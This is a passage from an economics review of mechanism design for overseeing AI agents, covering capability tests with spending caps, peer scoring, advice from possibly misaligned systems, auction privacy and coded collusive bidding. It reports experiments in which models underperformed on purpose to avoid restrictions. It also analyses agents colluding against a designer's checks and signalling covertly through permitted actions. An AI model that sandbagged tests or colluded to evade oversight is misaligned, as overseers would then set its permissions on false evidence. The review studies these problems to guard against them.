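Bergemann and colleagues study permissions in a version of the head office's budget problem, with an AI agent in place of the manager. The right budget is again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent wants to spend b more than that. Its ability, c, is the largest budget it can handle. The office doesn't know c, but it knows how b depends on c. The office tests the agent and caps its spending according to the score. An agent can score below its ability but not above it.

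When the bias b is known, the best cap is 1 − b, as before. Suppose a weak agent can handle budgets up to 0.9, a strong one can handle budgets up to 1, and the two are equally likely.

If the weak agent has a bias of 0.4 and the strong one a bias of 0.1, the office wants to cap the weak agent at 0.6 and the strong one at 0.9. It can announce these caps in advance. The strong agent has no reason to fail the test, because failing would get it the tighter cap, and the weak agent would like the looser cap but can't pass. The office therefore does as well as if it knew the agent's type. This holds whenever more capable agents are less biased.

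If the biases are swapped, so that the strong agent is the more biased one, the office would like to cap the weak agent at 0.9 and the strong one at 0.6. But the strong agent could then fail the test on purpose and get 0.9. Any cap that falls as the score rises gives it a reason to do this, so the office can only use a cap that rises or stays level. Since it would prefer a falling cap, its best option is to set the same cap for both agents. If the agent is equally likely to be weak or strong, the best single cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, or 1 − √0.085 = 0.71.

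| Rule when the strong agent is more biased | Loss with the weak agent | Loss with the strong agent | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps of 0.9 and 0.6, if the office knew the type | 0.009 | 0.075 | 0.042 |
| The same caps, set by test score | 0.009 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| One cap of 0.71 for both | 0.015 | 0.079 | 0.047 |

If bias rises with ability, using the test makes things worse than not running it. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, for a continuous range of abilities, no schedule of caps based on scores then does better than one cap for everybody. If agents of middling ability are the most biased, the office should give the middle group a common cap and relax it only for agents that demonstrate they are very capable.

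The result is hard to apply in practice because the office has to know which case it is in. Developers' safety policies often tie permissions to scores on tests of dangerous abilities, and Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. The result explains why models might underperform, but a company can't use it to decide whether to rely on the scores unless it knows whether its more capable models are better or worse aligned.

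The office also sets no floor on spending, because every agent in the model wants to spend either the right amount or too much. An agent with other aims could spend nothing on a project that needed a million. Adding a floor of zero would not hurt the office if the model is right about what agents want, and would limit the damage if it is wrong.

### Scoring agents against one another

When there are several agents, the designer can use what one agent knows about another. Suppose two programs inspect each software update, and half of all updates are faulty. Both programs see a good sign if the update is sound, but exactly one of them, chosen at random, sees a bad sign if it is faulty. The designer wants both programs to approve sound updates and reject faulty ones, but each program prefers to approve every update.

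A program that sees a good sign assigns probability 2/3 to the other having seen one too, and a program that sees a bad sign assigns probability 1 to the other having seen a good one. The designer can therefore score each report by how well the beliefs that go with it predict the other program's report. The score is twice the probability assigned to the other's actual report, minus the sum of the squared probabilities of each possible report.

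| A program's report | Score if the other reports good | Score if the other reports bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Bad | 1 | −1 |

If the other program is honest, a program that has seen a good sign has an expected payoff of 5/9 from honesty and 1/3 from lying. For a program that has seen a bad sign, the payoffs are 1 from honesty and 7/9 from lying. The designer adds a term that cancels the programs' preference for approving. She also forbids any decision that doesn't match the reports. Honest inspection is then an equilibrium, and she gets the decision she wants every time.

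Bergemann and colleagues show that the method can support any policy that the agents are physically able to carry out, as long as different types have different beliefs about the other agents. They assume here that any type can make any report, so the method doesn't depend on tests. But the designer must know what each type believes and be able to multiply the scores by as large a number as she needs. If two types expect a good report from the other agent with probabilities of 0.67 and 0.66, an agent of one type that claims to be the other lowers its expected score by only 0.0002, and the designer must multiply the score by 5,000 to deter a lie worth 1 to the agent. This may not be a problem in training, where a reward is just a number, but a designer who rewards agents with money or computer access would soon run out. Bergemann and colleagues call the result a benchmark. They also point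 to an experiment in which Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used peer scores in training language models and recovered most of the accuracy that the models had lost through training to deceive.

Honest reporting is only one of the equilibria. If one program always reports a good sign and the other always reports a bad one, neither gains by changing its report, and the designer rejects every update. The programs could also agree to report good signs whatever they see. Each would then score 7/9, rather than the average of 2/3 from honest reporting, and the designer would approve every faulty update. Either program could score even higher by breaking the agreement, but two copies of the same program might keep it.

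Bergemann and colleagues require only that the outcome they want is an equilibrium. They leave it to future work to find rules that exclude other equilibria and might deter collusion. One of their mechanisms does have a single equilibrium. Two agents with opposite biases receive rewards that depend on the difference between their actions, and the designer can bring both actions as close as she likes to the right one. But she has to know a curve linking one agent's bias to the other's, and a single Nash equilibrium still doesn't prevent two agents from deviating together.

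In another of their mechanisms, a weak program observes a strong program's bias and chooses the strong program's rewards. Each available scheme cancels one level of bias and also contains extreme actions, which tempt the strong program only if the scheme doesn't match its bias. The weak program dislikes those extremes, so it picks the right scheme even if it is somewhat biased itself, and the strong program chooses the right budget almost surely. But the mechanism can be a poor choice if the programs sometimes make mistakes. Suppose the extremes are budgets of 1.8 and −0.8 and the weak program honestly underestimates the bias by 0.1. The strong program then spends 1.8 whenever the right budget is above 0.9. The expected loss is 0.081, about the same as if the office had fixed the budget at 0.5 and used neither program.

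### Taking advice from an agent that may be misaligned

The designer can also make the decision herself and use the AI system only as an adviser. Two papers study what she can then guarantee without modelling how a misaligned adviser behaves.

In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) assume that an adviser reports truthfully with a known probability α and otherwise may say anything. Under the best rule, the decision-maker takes reports inside a trust region at face value and replaces any report outside it with a suitable one on the boundary.

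Suppose a farmer must estimate the chance of rain, rain is as likely as not, and her loss is the square of her error. Her adviser knows whether it will rain, but is truthful only with probability α and may otherwise say anything. If she sets her estimate to h when the adviser forecasts rain and to 1 − h when it forecasts sunshine, her expected loss in the worst case is α(1 − h)² + (1 − α)h². She minimizes this by setting h = α. With α = 0.8, she treats a confident forecast of rain as an 80 percent chance, and her expected loss is at most 0.16, compared with 0.20 if she believes every forecast and 0.25 if she ignores them all. With only two possible states, the adviser is no use when α is below one half. With more states the threshold can be much lower, in some cases one divided by the number of states, because a liar has no single opposite state to report.

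*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) limits what the AI system sees. For example, a treatment helps 40 percent of patients, and the designer gains 1 for each patient she treats correctly and loses 1 for each she treats wrongly. She lets the system see an attribute that splits patients into groups of 40 and 60 percent and asks how it relates to the treatment. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the system reports this, and she gains 0.4 per patient. At worst, the system falsely reports that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and none of the smaller group do. She can't detect the false report because it is consistent with the overall rate of 40 percent that she knows. She treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient.

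She can limit the damage by revealing less. If 25 percent of patients need treatment and the attribute picks out only 1 percent of all patients, the system can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1 percent. It can't make her treat the other 99 percent, because it would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment, which contradicts her data. Fudenberg and Liang prove that attributes that isolate small groups in this way give the best available tradeoffs between best-case and worst-case outcomes.

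Both results allow for anything a misaligned system might say, but the farmer still has to know how likely the adviser is to be truthful, and the doctor needs reliable overall figures.

### Sanctions and longer relationships

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose a much broader governance scheme that stays "agnostic to model internals", because they doubt that training can guarantee how an agent behaves once it has goals of its own. Public rules give each agent a standing, such as active, warned, fined or suspended. A monitor watches action logs and messages, and a controller changes the standing of any agent that breaks a rule. The same rules can govern a simple script or a language model, because they refer only to what agents visibly do.

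*Institutional AI* is a research programme centred on a short derivation. If agents would gain at most g by departing from the desired behaviour, a sanction larger than g removes the gain. Pierucci and colleagues say that this makes compliance each agent's dominant strategy, whatever its internal preferences. But the derivation shows only that compliance is a Nash equilibrium, because it compares complying and departing when all the others comply. The gain g also depends on what the agent wants, and an agent that doesn't mind being fined has no reason to comply. A sanction just above g is enough only if the monitor catches every violation. If it catches half, the sanction has to exceed 2g. Suspending an agent's access limits what it can do whatever its aims are, but only after the first violation.

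*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the model of Bergemann and colleagues to long-term relationships, in which an agent's type can change and its reports and actions today can affect its permissions tomorrow. Tian proves a revelation principle for this setting and distinguishes two functions of a test. Verification limits what an agent can claim, as when a program can't claim an ability it has failed to show. Monitoring produces evidence about what the agent is like or has done, and the designer must decide how to use it. Better monitoring gives her more options, but disclosing all the evidence isn't always best for her. The analysis also shows that even if the designer knew the agent's type exactly, she might get a worse result because she couldn't see its actions.

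### Whether AI systems have preferences in the required sense

Caps limit an agent whatever it wants, but the results on honesty and obedience hold only if the agent responds to rewards as if it had stable preferences. Bergemann and colleagues defend this premise in three ways. First, a system's preferences may be whatever its training rewarded. Second, "preferences" may be just a short description of consistent choices, with no claim about what goes on inside the system. Third, they expect market pressure to make systems more coherent, because an agent with inconsistent preferences can be led through a series of trades that each look good to it but together leave it poorer. They accept that preferences may depend on the prompt, so they read their results as holding for a given prompt.

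Researchers usually test consistency by looking for contradictory purchases, such as choosing apples when pears were cheaper and later pears when apples were cheaper. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 such tests in 2023. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), its average score was above 0.997 in all four areas tested, where 1 means no contradictions, and it did better than people in comparable experiments. But each choice involved only two goods, which leaves less room for contradictions. *Revealed Rationality* also cites a 2025 finding by Wen that telling a model to play a role, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, makes its choices substantially less consistent.

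Newer models also look consistent when they choose between pairs of outcomes. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), researchers fitted a ranking to each of seven models in four areas, including animals and public policy. The rankings predicted choices not used in the fitting with 94 percent accuracy on average. The paper's subtitle nevertheless refers to a "utility-behavior gap". Such a gap would be a serious problem for a mechanism designer, who needs the agent to work for the outcomes it ranks highly.

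*Incoherent Values?* (2026) argues that fitting a ranking to a fixed list of statements is too easy a test. It instead checks whether a model's preferences carry over when the statements are varied step by step. Mazeika and colleagues claimed in 2025 that coherence grows with scale, but in this test GPT-5.4 was coherent 58.6 percent of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini 74.3 percent. Letting models reason before answering seemed to matter more than size.

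Other work suggests that the answer depends on what a designer requires of the preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found every model in its sample to be averse to risk, and distinguishes coherence about economic content from indifference to details that shouldn't matter. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found large inconsistencies in the values models assign on a person's behalf, depending on how researchers ask the question, though this is only indirect evidence about what the models would choose for themselves. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty predicted their later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did, which is a reason to screen by behaviour rather than by interview. *A Survey of Reinforcement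 Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

The premise therefore seems reasonable for a particular model doing a well-defined task under a fixed prompt, and doubtful beyond that. Screening works only if the premise holds from the test to the job, and an agent's bias can change between the two without any deception. Suppose an agent shows a bias of 0.1 in the head office's test and gets a cap of 0.9, but has a bias of 0.4 under the prompts it receives at work. The expected loss is then 0.102, compared with 0.083 if the office had fixed the budget at 0.5.

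### What looking inside could add

Bergemann and colleagues study only how agents respond to incentives, but they regard research on the internals of AI systems as complementary. They illustrate this by returning to the budget problem, this time assuming that every agent can handle any budget and the office is unsure only about the bias. Any agent can claim any bias, so the office learns nothing by asking. The best rule is a single cap equal to 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, provided no possible bias exceeds that cap.

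In this model, "interpretability" means how little the bias left by a training method varies around its average. With the manager's bias known to be 0.2, the best cap was 0.8 and the loss was 0.029. If the bias is instead equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the best cap falls to 0.78 and the loss rises to 0.033. Reducing uncertainty about the bias helps more when the average bias is low, because the office gives a well-aligned agent more freedom and so loses more if it is wrong about the agent.

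The effect can reverse when the average bias is high. A known bias of 0.4 leads to a loss of 0.075, but a bias equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5 leads to a loss of 0.073. The cap restrains the more biased agent, and the office benefits from the less biased one.

The comparison is between two training methods, one of which produces more varied agents. The office would still benefit from being able to inspect the particular agent it has. If it learned whether the agent's bias was 0.3 or 0.5, it could set the cap at 0.7 or 0.5 respectively, and the average loss would fall from 0.073 to 0.069. Asking the agent wouldn't work, because an agent with a bias of 0.5 would claim 0.3 to get the looser cap.

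## When what an agent reveals is used against it later

The proof that honest bidding is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction covers only the bidder's gain from that auction. Suppose the auctioneer has a similar painting to sell next month and keeps the bids from this one. Three agents again value each painting at 10, 7 and 4. If they bid honestly today, the first agent wins and pays 7, and next month the auctioneer sets a minimum price of 9.90. The agent gains 3 this month and 0.10 next month. Had it bid 7.50 today, it would still have won at 7, and a minimum price of 7.40 next month would have left it a gain of 2.60. The lower bid is risky because a rival might have bid 8, so the agent now has to guess what its rivals will bid, which the second-price rule was meant to make unnecessary.

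For given messages from the other agents, let g(m) be an agent's gain in the mechanism from sending the message m, r(m) the record this leaves, and L(r) the agent's later gain when somebody acts on that record. The agent wants to maximise g(m) + L(r(m)), but a proof that honesty is best in the mechanism covers only g(m). Honesty still maximises the sum if the record doesn't depend on the message, or if the agent would lose more in the mechanism from any lie than it would gain later. Incentive properties therefore depend on the whole sequence of interactions, and a designer can't establish them by studying one mechanism in the sequence.

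### A seller who remembers

Suppose a firm rents a machine for a year at a time. The machine is worth 2 a year to a high-value firm and 1 a year to a low-value firm, and the owner doesn't know which kind she faces. She sets a price each year for two years and can't commit in the first year to the second year's price. Both sides value a gain in the second year at 0.9 of the same gain in the first.

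If there were only one year, the firm would do best to accept any price below its value, but with two years, accepting can raise the price it faces in the second. Suppose only a high-value firm would accept the first price. If the firm accepts, the owner knows its value is 2 and charges it 2 in the second year. If it refuses, she concludes that its value is low and charges 1, which gives a high-value firm a gain of 0.9 × (2 − 1) = 0.9. The high-value firm therefore accepts a first price of p only if 2 − p is at least 0.9, so it pays at most 1.1.

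This hurts the owner too. Suppose 60 percent of firms are high-value. If she could commit to charging 2 in both years, she would expect 0.6 × (2 + 1.8) = 2.28. If she can't commit, her best first price is 1.1. High-value firms then pay 1.1 in the first year and 2 in the second, low-value firms pay nothing in the first year and 1 in the second, and she expects 0.6 × (1.1 + 1.8) + 0.4 × 0.9 = 2.10.

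Adding a third year makes the problem worse, because no first-year price makes all the high-value firms accept and all the low-value firms refuse. A high-value firm that refuses in the first year gets a low price in the next two, which is worth 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 to it, so it would reveal itself by accepting only if the first-year price were 0.29 or less. But a low-value firm would also accept that price, gain 0.71, and then refuse to pay 2 in later years.

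Economists call this the ratchet effect. The term comes from planned economies, where a factory that beat its target got a higher target the next year. Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole analysed it in 1985 for a planner who revises a firm's incentives after seeing its performance. In 1988, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole studied a firm whose ability could lie anywhere in a range. They found that when the principal can revise the terms after the first period, no first-period scheme gets firms of every ability to reveal their ability.

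The person who uses the information need not be the one who collected it. *Private From Whom?* (Gao and Tang, 2025) gives the example of the Walt Disney Company, which bought 27,400 acres for Walt Disney World through shell companies over eighteen months. If the first sellers had known who was buying, the remaining landowners would have raised their prices.

### Rivals who read the bids

Firms often bid for something they will use to compete with one another, such as an oil lease, radio spectrum or a patent licence. If the seller announces the winning bid, competitors can work out how strong the winner is. Bidders know this and change their bids to influence what competitors will think.

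*Optimal bid disclosure in license auctions with downstream interaction* (Fan, Jun and Wolfstetter, 2014) models two firms that bid for a licence to use a cheaper production process. For example, each firm might have a cost of 40 per unit, which the licence would cut by an amount between 0 and 40 that only that firm knows. After a first-price auction, both firms choose how much to produce, and the market price is 100 minus their total output.

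Suppose the winner's cost falls by 20. If the loser knows this, it produces 13.3 units, the winner produces 33.3, and the winner's profit is 1,111. If the loser instead infers from the winning bid that the cost fell by 30, it produces only 10 units and the winner's profit rises to 1,225. So every bidder has a reason to exaggerate. In equilibrium, everyone expects the exaggeration and nobody is fooled, but it still raises the bids. A firm with a cost reduction of 20 bids 541, compared with 444 if its rival were going to learn its costs anyway.

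Earlier research had taken this as a reason to announce the winning bid. Fan and colleagues point out that a seller deciding whether to do so should instead compare it with keeping the bids secret, so that the rival never learns the costs. In the example, the seller expects 770 if she announces the winning bid and 789 if she discloses nothing. With secret bids, a winner whose costs have hardly fallen looks like an average winner, so the loser still cuts its output. Winning is then worth more to weak firms, and their higher bids more than make up for the lower bids of the strongest firms, though the firms would prefer disclosure.

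When firms compete by setting prices, each wants its rivals to think it has high costs. *The Consequences of Information Revealed in Auctions* (Katzman and Rhodes-Kropf, 2008) considers firms that bid for the right to enter a market with one established supplier. The supplier will set a higher price if it thinks the entrant has high costs, so firms bid less when the seller will announce the winning bid. In some cases, this incentive to bid low is so strong that there is no equilibrium in which firms with lower costs bid more.

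Announcing the bid also affects who takes part. If bids stay secret, the established supplier will overestimate the strength of the weakest possible winner and set a low price. Firms about that weak may then decide not to bid, even though they would have bid if bids were announced. This partly offsets the seller's gain from secrecy. In a market where firms choose quantities, the effect is reversed, and weak firms are more likely to bid when bids stay secret.

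A seller who prefers secrecy has to convince the bidders that she will keep it. An ascending auction convinces them because the price stops when the second-last bidder quits, so nobody learns how high the winner would have gone. Katzman and Rhodes-Kropf note that even a well-meaning seller's promise of secrecy may not be enough, since an American government agency may face a freedom-of-information request for the bids.

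### What the designer can safely publish

Suppose the buyer of the painting must hire a restorer, who charges more if he thinks the buyer values the painting highly. If the auctioneer publishes the winning bid of 10, the buyer will wish it had bid less. If she publishes only the price of 7, the restorer learns that the buyer's value is at least 7, and he would have learned the same thing whatever winning bid the buyer made.

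In *Mechanism Design with Aftermarkets*, Dworczak (2020) generalises this example. Under what he calls a cutoff rule, an agent gets the object if its report exceeds a threshold, which may be a rival's bid, a minimum price or a random number. The designer may publish information that depends on the winner's threshold, but for a given threshold, that information can't depend on the winner's type. A second-price auction that publishes the price follows such a rule, but a first-price auction that does so doesn't, because the price is the winner's own bid.

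Dworczak shows that for any cutoff rule, any later market and any distribution of types, some system of payments makes honest reporting an equilibrium. The only condition is that a higher type gains at least as much from winning as a lower type when outsiders' beliefs are held fixed. For any other kind of rule, there is some later market and some distribution of types for which no system of payments makes honest reporting an equilibrium.

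The designer may still have to adjust the payments to account for the later market, because that market affects what winning is worth. The model also covers only dealings between the winner and outsiders, so it doesn't protect a losing bidder who will meet the same rivals again next month.

Dworczak's result also helps a designer decide how much to publish. With only one possible buyer, she can do as well with a cutoff rule that publishes nothing informative as with any other cutoff rule, because she can choose the distribution of the threshold directly. With several buyers, the threshold depends on the rivals' bids, and publishing the price may work better than publishing nothing.

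### An auctioneer who misuses the bids

The auctioneer sees the bids first and can use them before the sale is over. Vickrey worried, for example, that she could add a fake bid. If the sealed bids are 10, 7 and 4, she can invent a bid of 9.90 and charge the agent that bid 10 that amount instead of 7. The agent can't tell that no rival bid that much.

*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies auctioneers who might cheat. It calls a deviation from the rules safe if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation, and an auction credible if no safe deviation would increase what the auctioneer expects to earn. The paper quotes a Connecticut auctioneer who charged a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot of a second-price sale, even when the next bid was much lower. A bidder who expects this will bid less than the item is worth to them, as in a first-price auction.

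The first-price auction is the only sealed revenue-maximising auction that passes this test, and the ascending auction is the only revenue-maximising auction that passes it with honesty as a dominant strategy. A seller who wants the most revenue therefore can't have sealed bids, credibility and honesty as a dominant strategy together. These results rely on the earlier assumptions about values and payments. They also require that the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately and that the distribution of values is regular, meaning that θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ) rises with the value θ, where F(θ) is the probability of a value up to θ and f is the density. The result for the ascending auction also needs some technical conditions.

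The risk of losing the sale keeps the auctioneer honest in an ascending auction. Suppose bidders' values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the second-to-last bidder quits at a price of 0.6. The auctioneer can sell at 0.6 or invent rival bids until the price reaches 0.7. The remaining bidder's value is at least 0.7 with probability 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, so cheating brings in 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525 on average, which is less than 0.6.

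This argument holds only if the minimum price is the one that maximises revenue, which is 0.5 in the example. If the auctioneer starts the auction at 0.3 and one bidder quits immediately, she can sell to the other for 0.3. Pushing the price up to 0.5 with fake bids would earn her 0.5 × 0.5/0.7 = 0.357 on average, so she would cheat. Akbarpour and Li's general proof uses the same idea. If a safe deviation from an ascending auction were profitable, the auctioneer could have announced it as part of the rules, because honest bidding remains the best strategy against any safe deviation. The original auction would therefore not have maximised revenue.

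If groups of bidders can compare their observations after the auction, the auctioneer can deviate in fewer ways without being detected, because a single innocent explanation has to fit everything the group knows. An auction that is credible without such comparisons therefore remains credible when bidders can make them.

Akbarpour and Li assume that everyone knows what the object is worth to the seller. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) drops this assumption, and the first-price auction stops being credible. In their example, two bidders each have a value of 1 or 2 with equal probability. The seller's cost is either 0 or 0.7, and only she knows which. Under the best first-price rules, she sets a minimum price of 1 if her cost is 0 and a minimum price of 2 if it is 0.7. A bidder with a value of 2 offers 5/3 when the minimum is 1.

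Suppose her cost is 0 and the first bidder has offered 5/3. Under the rules, she should tell the second bidder that the minimum is 1, in which case she will sell for 5/3. But she can tell him it is 2. Half the time he pays 2, and otherwise she sells to the first bidder for 5/3, so she averages 1.83 instead of 1.67. Neither bidder can tell that she broke the rules. Bidders who expect her to do this will offer less, and she ends up with a lower profit than if she could bind herself to the rules.

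Banchio and colleagues prove that no sealed auction can be both credible and optimal when the seller's cost is private and can lie anywhere in a range. The ascending auction can still be both, because a seller who knows that the first bidder would pay a certain price does best to ask whether the second will beat it and then let them compete, as the rules require. The Dutch auction is credible when the cost is known but may not be when it is private, because the seller can secretly lower the minimum price for the last bidder after the others have declined. Announcing the minimum price publicly makes the best first-price auction credible again.

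### Making the outcome say little about any one report

A credible auctioneer follows the rules, but later users can still learn from the outcome. One remedy is to add chance to the outcome so that nobody can infer much about any single report from it. Computer scientists measure this with differential privacy. Let t and t′ be two lists of reports that differ only in one agent's report. A mechanism M, which draws its outcome partly at random, is ε-differentially private if

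P[M(t) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(t′) is in S]

for all such pairs of lists and every set S of possible outcomes. With ε = 0.1, changing one report can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.105.

McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, pointed out that this also limits the gain from lying. Suppose an agent's payoff always lies between 0 and 1. Let U be its expected payoff from an honest report and V its expected payoff from a lie. Lying raises the probability of each outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so V ≤ e^ε U, which means that U is at least e^(−ε)V. The gain from lying is therefore

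V − U ≤ (1 − e^(−ε))V ≤ 1 − e^(−ε).

*Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014), a set of course notes, calls a mechanism approximately dominant strategy truthful if no agent can ever gain more than a stated amount by lying. For ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.095, whatever the other agents report.

The bound also covers later consequences, as long as they depend only on the published outcome and the agent's total payoff still lies between 0 and 1. Anything a rival or future seller works out from a private outcome is just as private. But the bound doesn't cover a designer who keeps the original reports and uses them herself.

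Suppose 1,000 voters each name a route for a drain, with 400 choosing the northern route, 390 the middle one and 210 the southern one. The designer draws a route at random, with probability proportional to e^(ε × votes/2). With ε = 0.1, the northern route has a 62 percent chance, the middle route 38 percent and the southern route almost none. If one supporter of the southern route names the middle one instead, the middle route's chance rises by only 1.2 percentage points. The drawback of this protection is that the middle route often wins despite having fewer votes than the northern one.

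Differential privacy doesn't suit the sale of a single painting if the outcome includes who gets it. With ε = 0.1, an agent that raised its bid from 0 to 10 could improve its chance of winning by a factor of at most 1.105, so the auctioneer would be choosing the winner almost at random. The method works best for decisions about large groups, where one report doesn't need to matter much.

The bound limits what an agent can gain by lying to 0.095, but it also limits what the agent can gain by being honest instead of lying to 0.095, because the definition treats the two reports alike. An agent that finds honesty slightly embarrassing, or doesn't want to work out its preferences, may therefore send a false report. In some examples, lying is a dominant strategy. One false report does little harm, but hundreds of them can change the result completely.

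One reply is to occasionally use a second mechanism that penalizes lying. Suppose a town chooses sites for swimming pools from the addresses that residents report. With probability q, it picks the sites at random and lets each household use only the pool nearest its reported address. If a false address then leaves a household worse off by at least 0.2 on average, honesty is strictly better whenever 0.2q exceeds (1 − q)(1 − e^(−ε)), the largest possible expected gain from lying in the private mechanism, which the town uses the rest of the time.

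With ε = 0.1, q must be about one third, which is undesirably high. With ε = 0.001, q can be as low as half a percent, but a smaller ε also makes the main decision more random unless many people take part. In the drain vote, the northern route would be barely more likely to win than the others with 1,000 voters, but it would win 99 percent of the time with a million voters split in the same proportions. The threat also takes away some privacy, since the pool a household may use reveals roughly which address it reported.

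*The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (2012) uses payments instead. Suppose the designer picks each outcome with probability proportional to e^(εW/2), where W is the total value that the agents report for it. These probabilities maximise the average of W plus 2/ε times the entropy, a measure of how random the draw is. The entropy depends only on the probabilities, so the argument for the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule still works, and honesty is exactly optimal if each agent pays for the effect of its report on the rest of this sum. However, the payments also depend on the reports, so the designer has to protect them too, and a small lie may still lower an agent's payoff very little.

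A designer can also compare what an agent gains from honesty with what it might lose later. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) mentions health insurance and employment as areas where private information might later be used. If an agent could lose at most 50 this way, then under a mechanism with ε = 0.1, reporting honestly raises its expected loss by at most 0.095 × 50 = 4.75 compared with any other report. The agent then does better by being honest if the mechanism itself rewards honesty by more than that.

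### Which auction reveals least, and to whom

A designer who doesn't want to add randomness can still choose the order in which the auctioneer asks questions. Gao and Tang compare auction formats that produce the same winner and price. One format reveals more to a person than another if it lets that person distinguish more of the possible combinations of values. They assume that the auctioneer follows the rules, talks to each bidder separately and can't forget an answer, and they exclude cryptography and outside mediators.

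| Format | What the auctioneer learns | What a losing bidder learns besides having lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed first-price | Every bid | Nothing |
| Dutch | The winning bid, and that the others would have bid less | The winning bid |
| Sealed second-price | Every bid | Nothing |
| Ascending | When each loser quit, but not how high the winner would have gone | Nothing |
| Ascending-join | The price, and less about the other losers than in an ascending auction | Possibly the second-highest value among the bidders asked earlier |

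The ascending auction is better for privacy than the sealed second-price auction, because it reveals the same to bidders and less to the auctioneer. The sealed first-price auction and the Dutch auction can't be ranked this way. In the ascending-join auction, a format proposed by Haupt and Hitzig, two bidders compete until one quits. The auctioneer then asks each new bidder whether its value is above the current second-highest value. With more than two bidders, she learns less than she would in an ascending auction, but each new bidder learns something from the question.

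Gao and Tang show that this conflict is common. Suppose a bidder's value is either 4 or 6. If the best rival's value is 5, the auctioneer has to find out which it is. If the best rival's value is 10, the bidder loses either way, so an auctioneer who asks learns something she doesn't need. But if she asks only in the first case, a bidder who isn't asked can tell that the best rival's value isn't 5.

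The designer can mix formats to balance these drawbacks. For example, she can start with a Dutch auction and switch to sealed bids if nobody has accepted by a set price. The auctioneer then learns a high value only if that bidder wins, and low values stay hidden from rivals. Gao and Tang suggest that for a one-off construction contract, hiding a firm's costs from its competitors may matter more than hiding them from the auctioneer. In online advertising, bidders may have more reason to worry about the auctioneer, who may use today's bids to set tomorrow's minimum prices.

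## When permitted outputs carry messages

A firm that hides its costs from competitors wants its bids to reveal as little as possible, but other agents want to share information against the designer's wishes. Even if she has closed every channel meant for talking, they can still communicate through the actions she permits. American telephone companies did this in the 1990s through the amounts they bid.

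### Bids that named a market

Between August 1996 and January 1997, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctioned three radio licences, called D, E and F, in each of 493 local markets. Bidding on all 1,479 licences continued in rounds until nobody wanted to raise any bid. Companies typed their bids in whole dollars, and after each round the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name. Its rules barred companies that wanted licences in the same markets from discussing their bidding.

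US West and McLeod both wanted the D licence for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378. These are some of their bids.

| Round | Bidder | Market | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | McLeod | Rochester | $795,000 |
| 59 | US West | Rochester | $875,000 |
| 59 | US West | Waterloo | $313,378 |
| 60 | McLeod | Waterloo | $345,000 |
| 62 | McLeod | Rochester | $963,000 |
| 64 | US West | Rochester | $1,059,000 |
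| 64 | US West | Marshalltown | $62,378 |
| 65 | McLeod | Marshalltown | $69,000 |

McLeod had led in Waterloo, Iowa, since round 24 with a bid of $287,000. Then US West entered and outbid it, using the last three digits of its bid to tell McLeod why. McLeod had to bid $58,000 more than its earlier bid to get Waterloo back. When McLeod bid on Rochester again, US West did the same thing in Marshalltown. McLeod then gave up on Rochester.

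Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, searched the auction's 23,157 bids for similar cases, in which a company had just lost the lead to a rival in one market and then outbid that rival in another market where the company had shown no recent interest. They found 37 episodes, 32 of them started by six of the 153 registered bidders. The bids contained a market number in 23 episodes, and in 12 of these the senders won the licence they wanted within five rounds. Senders also succeeded in 7 of the 14 episodes without a number, so the digits may not have been essential. Cramton and Schwartz call their evidence circumstantial and make no claim about what the companies intended.

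The punishments raised prices in the markets where they occurred. In the markets that companies won by signalling, Cramton and Schwartz estimated that prices were too low by a total of $12 million to $18 million, a small amount for an auction that raised over $2 billion. But a company has to punish a rival only when the rival competes, so these markets don't show how often the threat alone kept rivals away.

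The six companies paid an average of $2.52 per inhabitant for their D and E licences, while the others paid $4.34. After adjusting for differences between markets and for one unusually high-paying bidder, the figures were $3.06 and $4.41. The six may have paid less because they signalled, or because they were better at bidding in other ways. For the F licences, which the FCC had reserved for smaller companies and which attracted more competition, both groups paid about $1.66.

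The FCC fined Mercury, one of the six, but later reversed the decision because its rules hadn't made clear that coded bids were forbidden, according to RCR Wireless' *Carriers Say DOJ Consent Decrees Overpublicized Lawsuit Filings*. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Sues Three Firms Over FCC Auction Practices* (1998) announced lawsuits against Mercury and two other companies, along with proposed settlements. The department argued that the coded bids had led to agreements not to compete, and that the government had received less money for licences in Indianapolis, Toledo and Lubbock as a result.

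### From free digits to a short menu

Since its sixteenth auction, the FCC has also required bidders to click on one of a few amounts that it calculates. Bajari and Yeo (2008) report in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* that bidders had nine amounts to choose from in two large auctions, which began in 2000 and 2006. The lowest was the smallest bid the FCC would accept, and the highest was typically 80 to 90 percent above the current leading bid.

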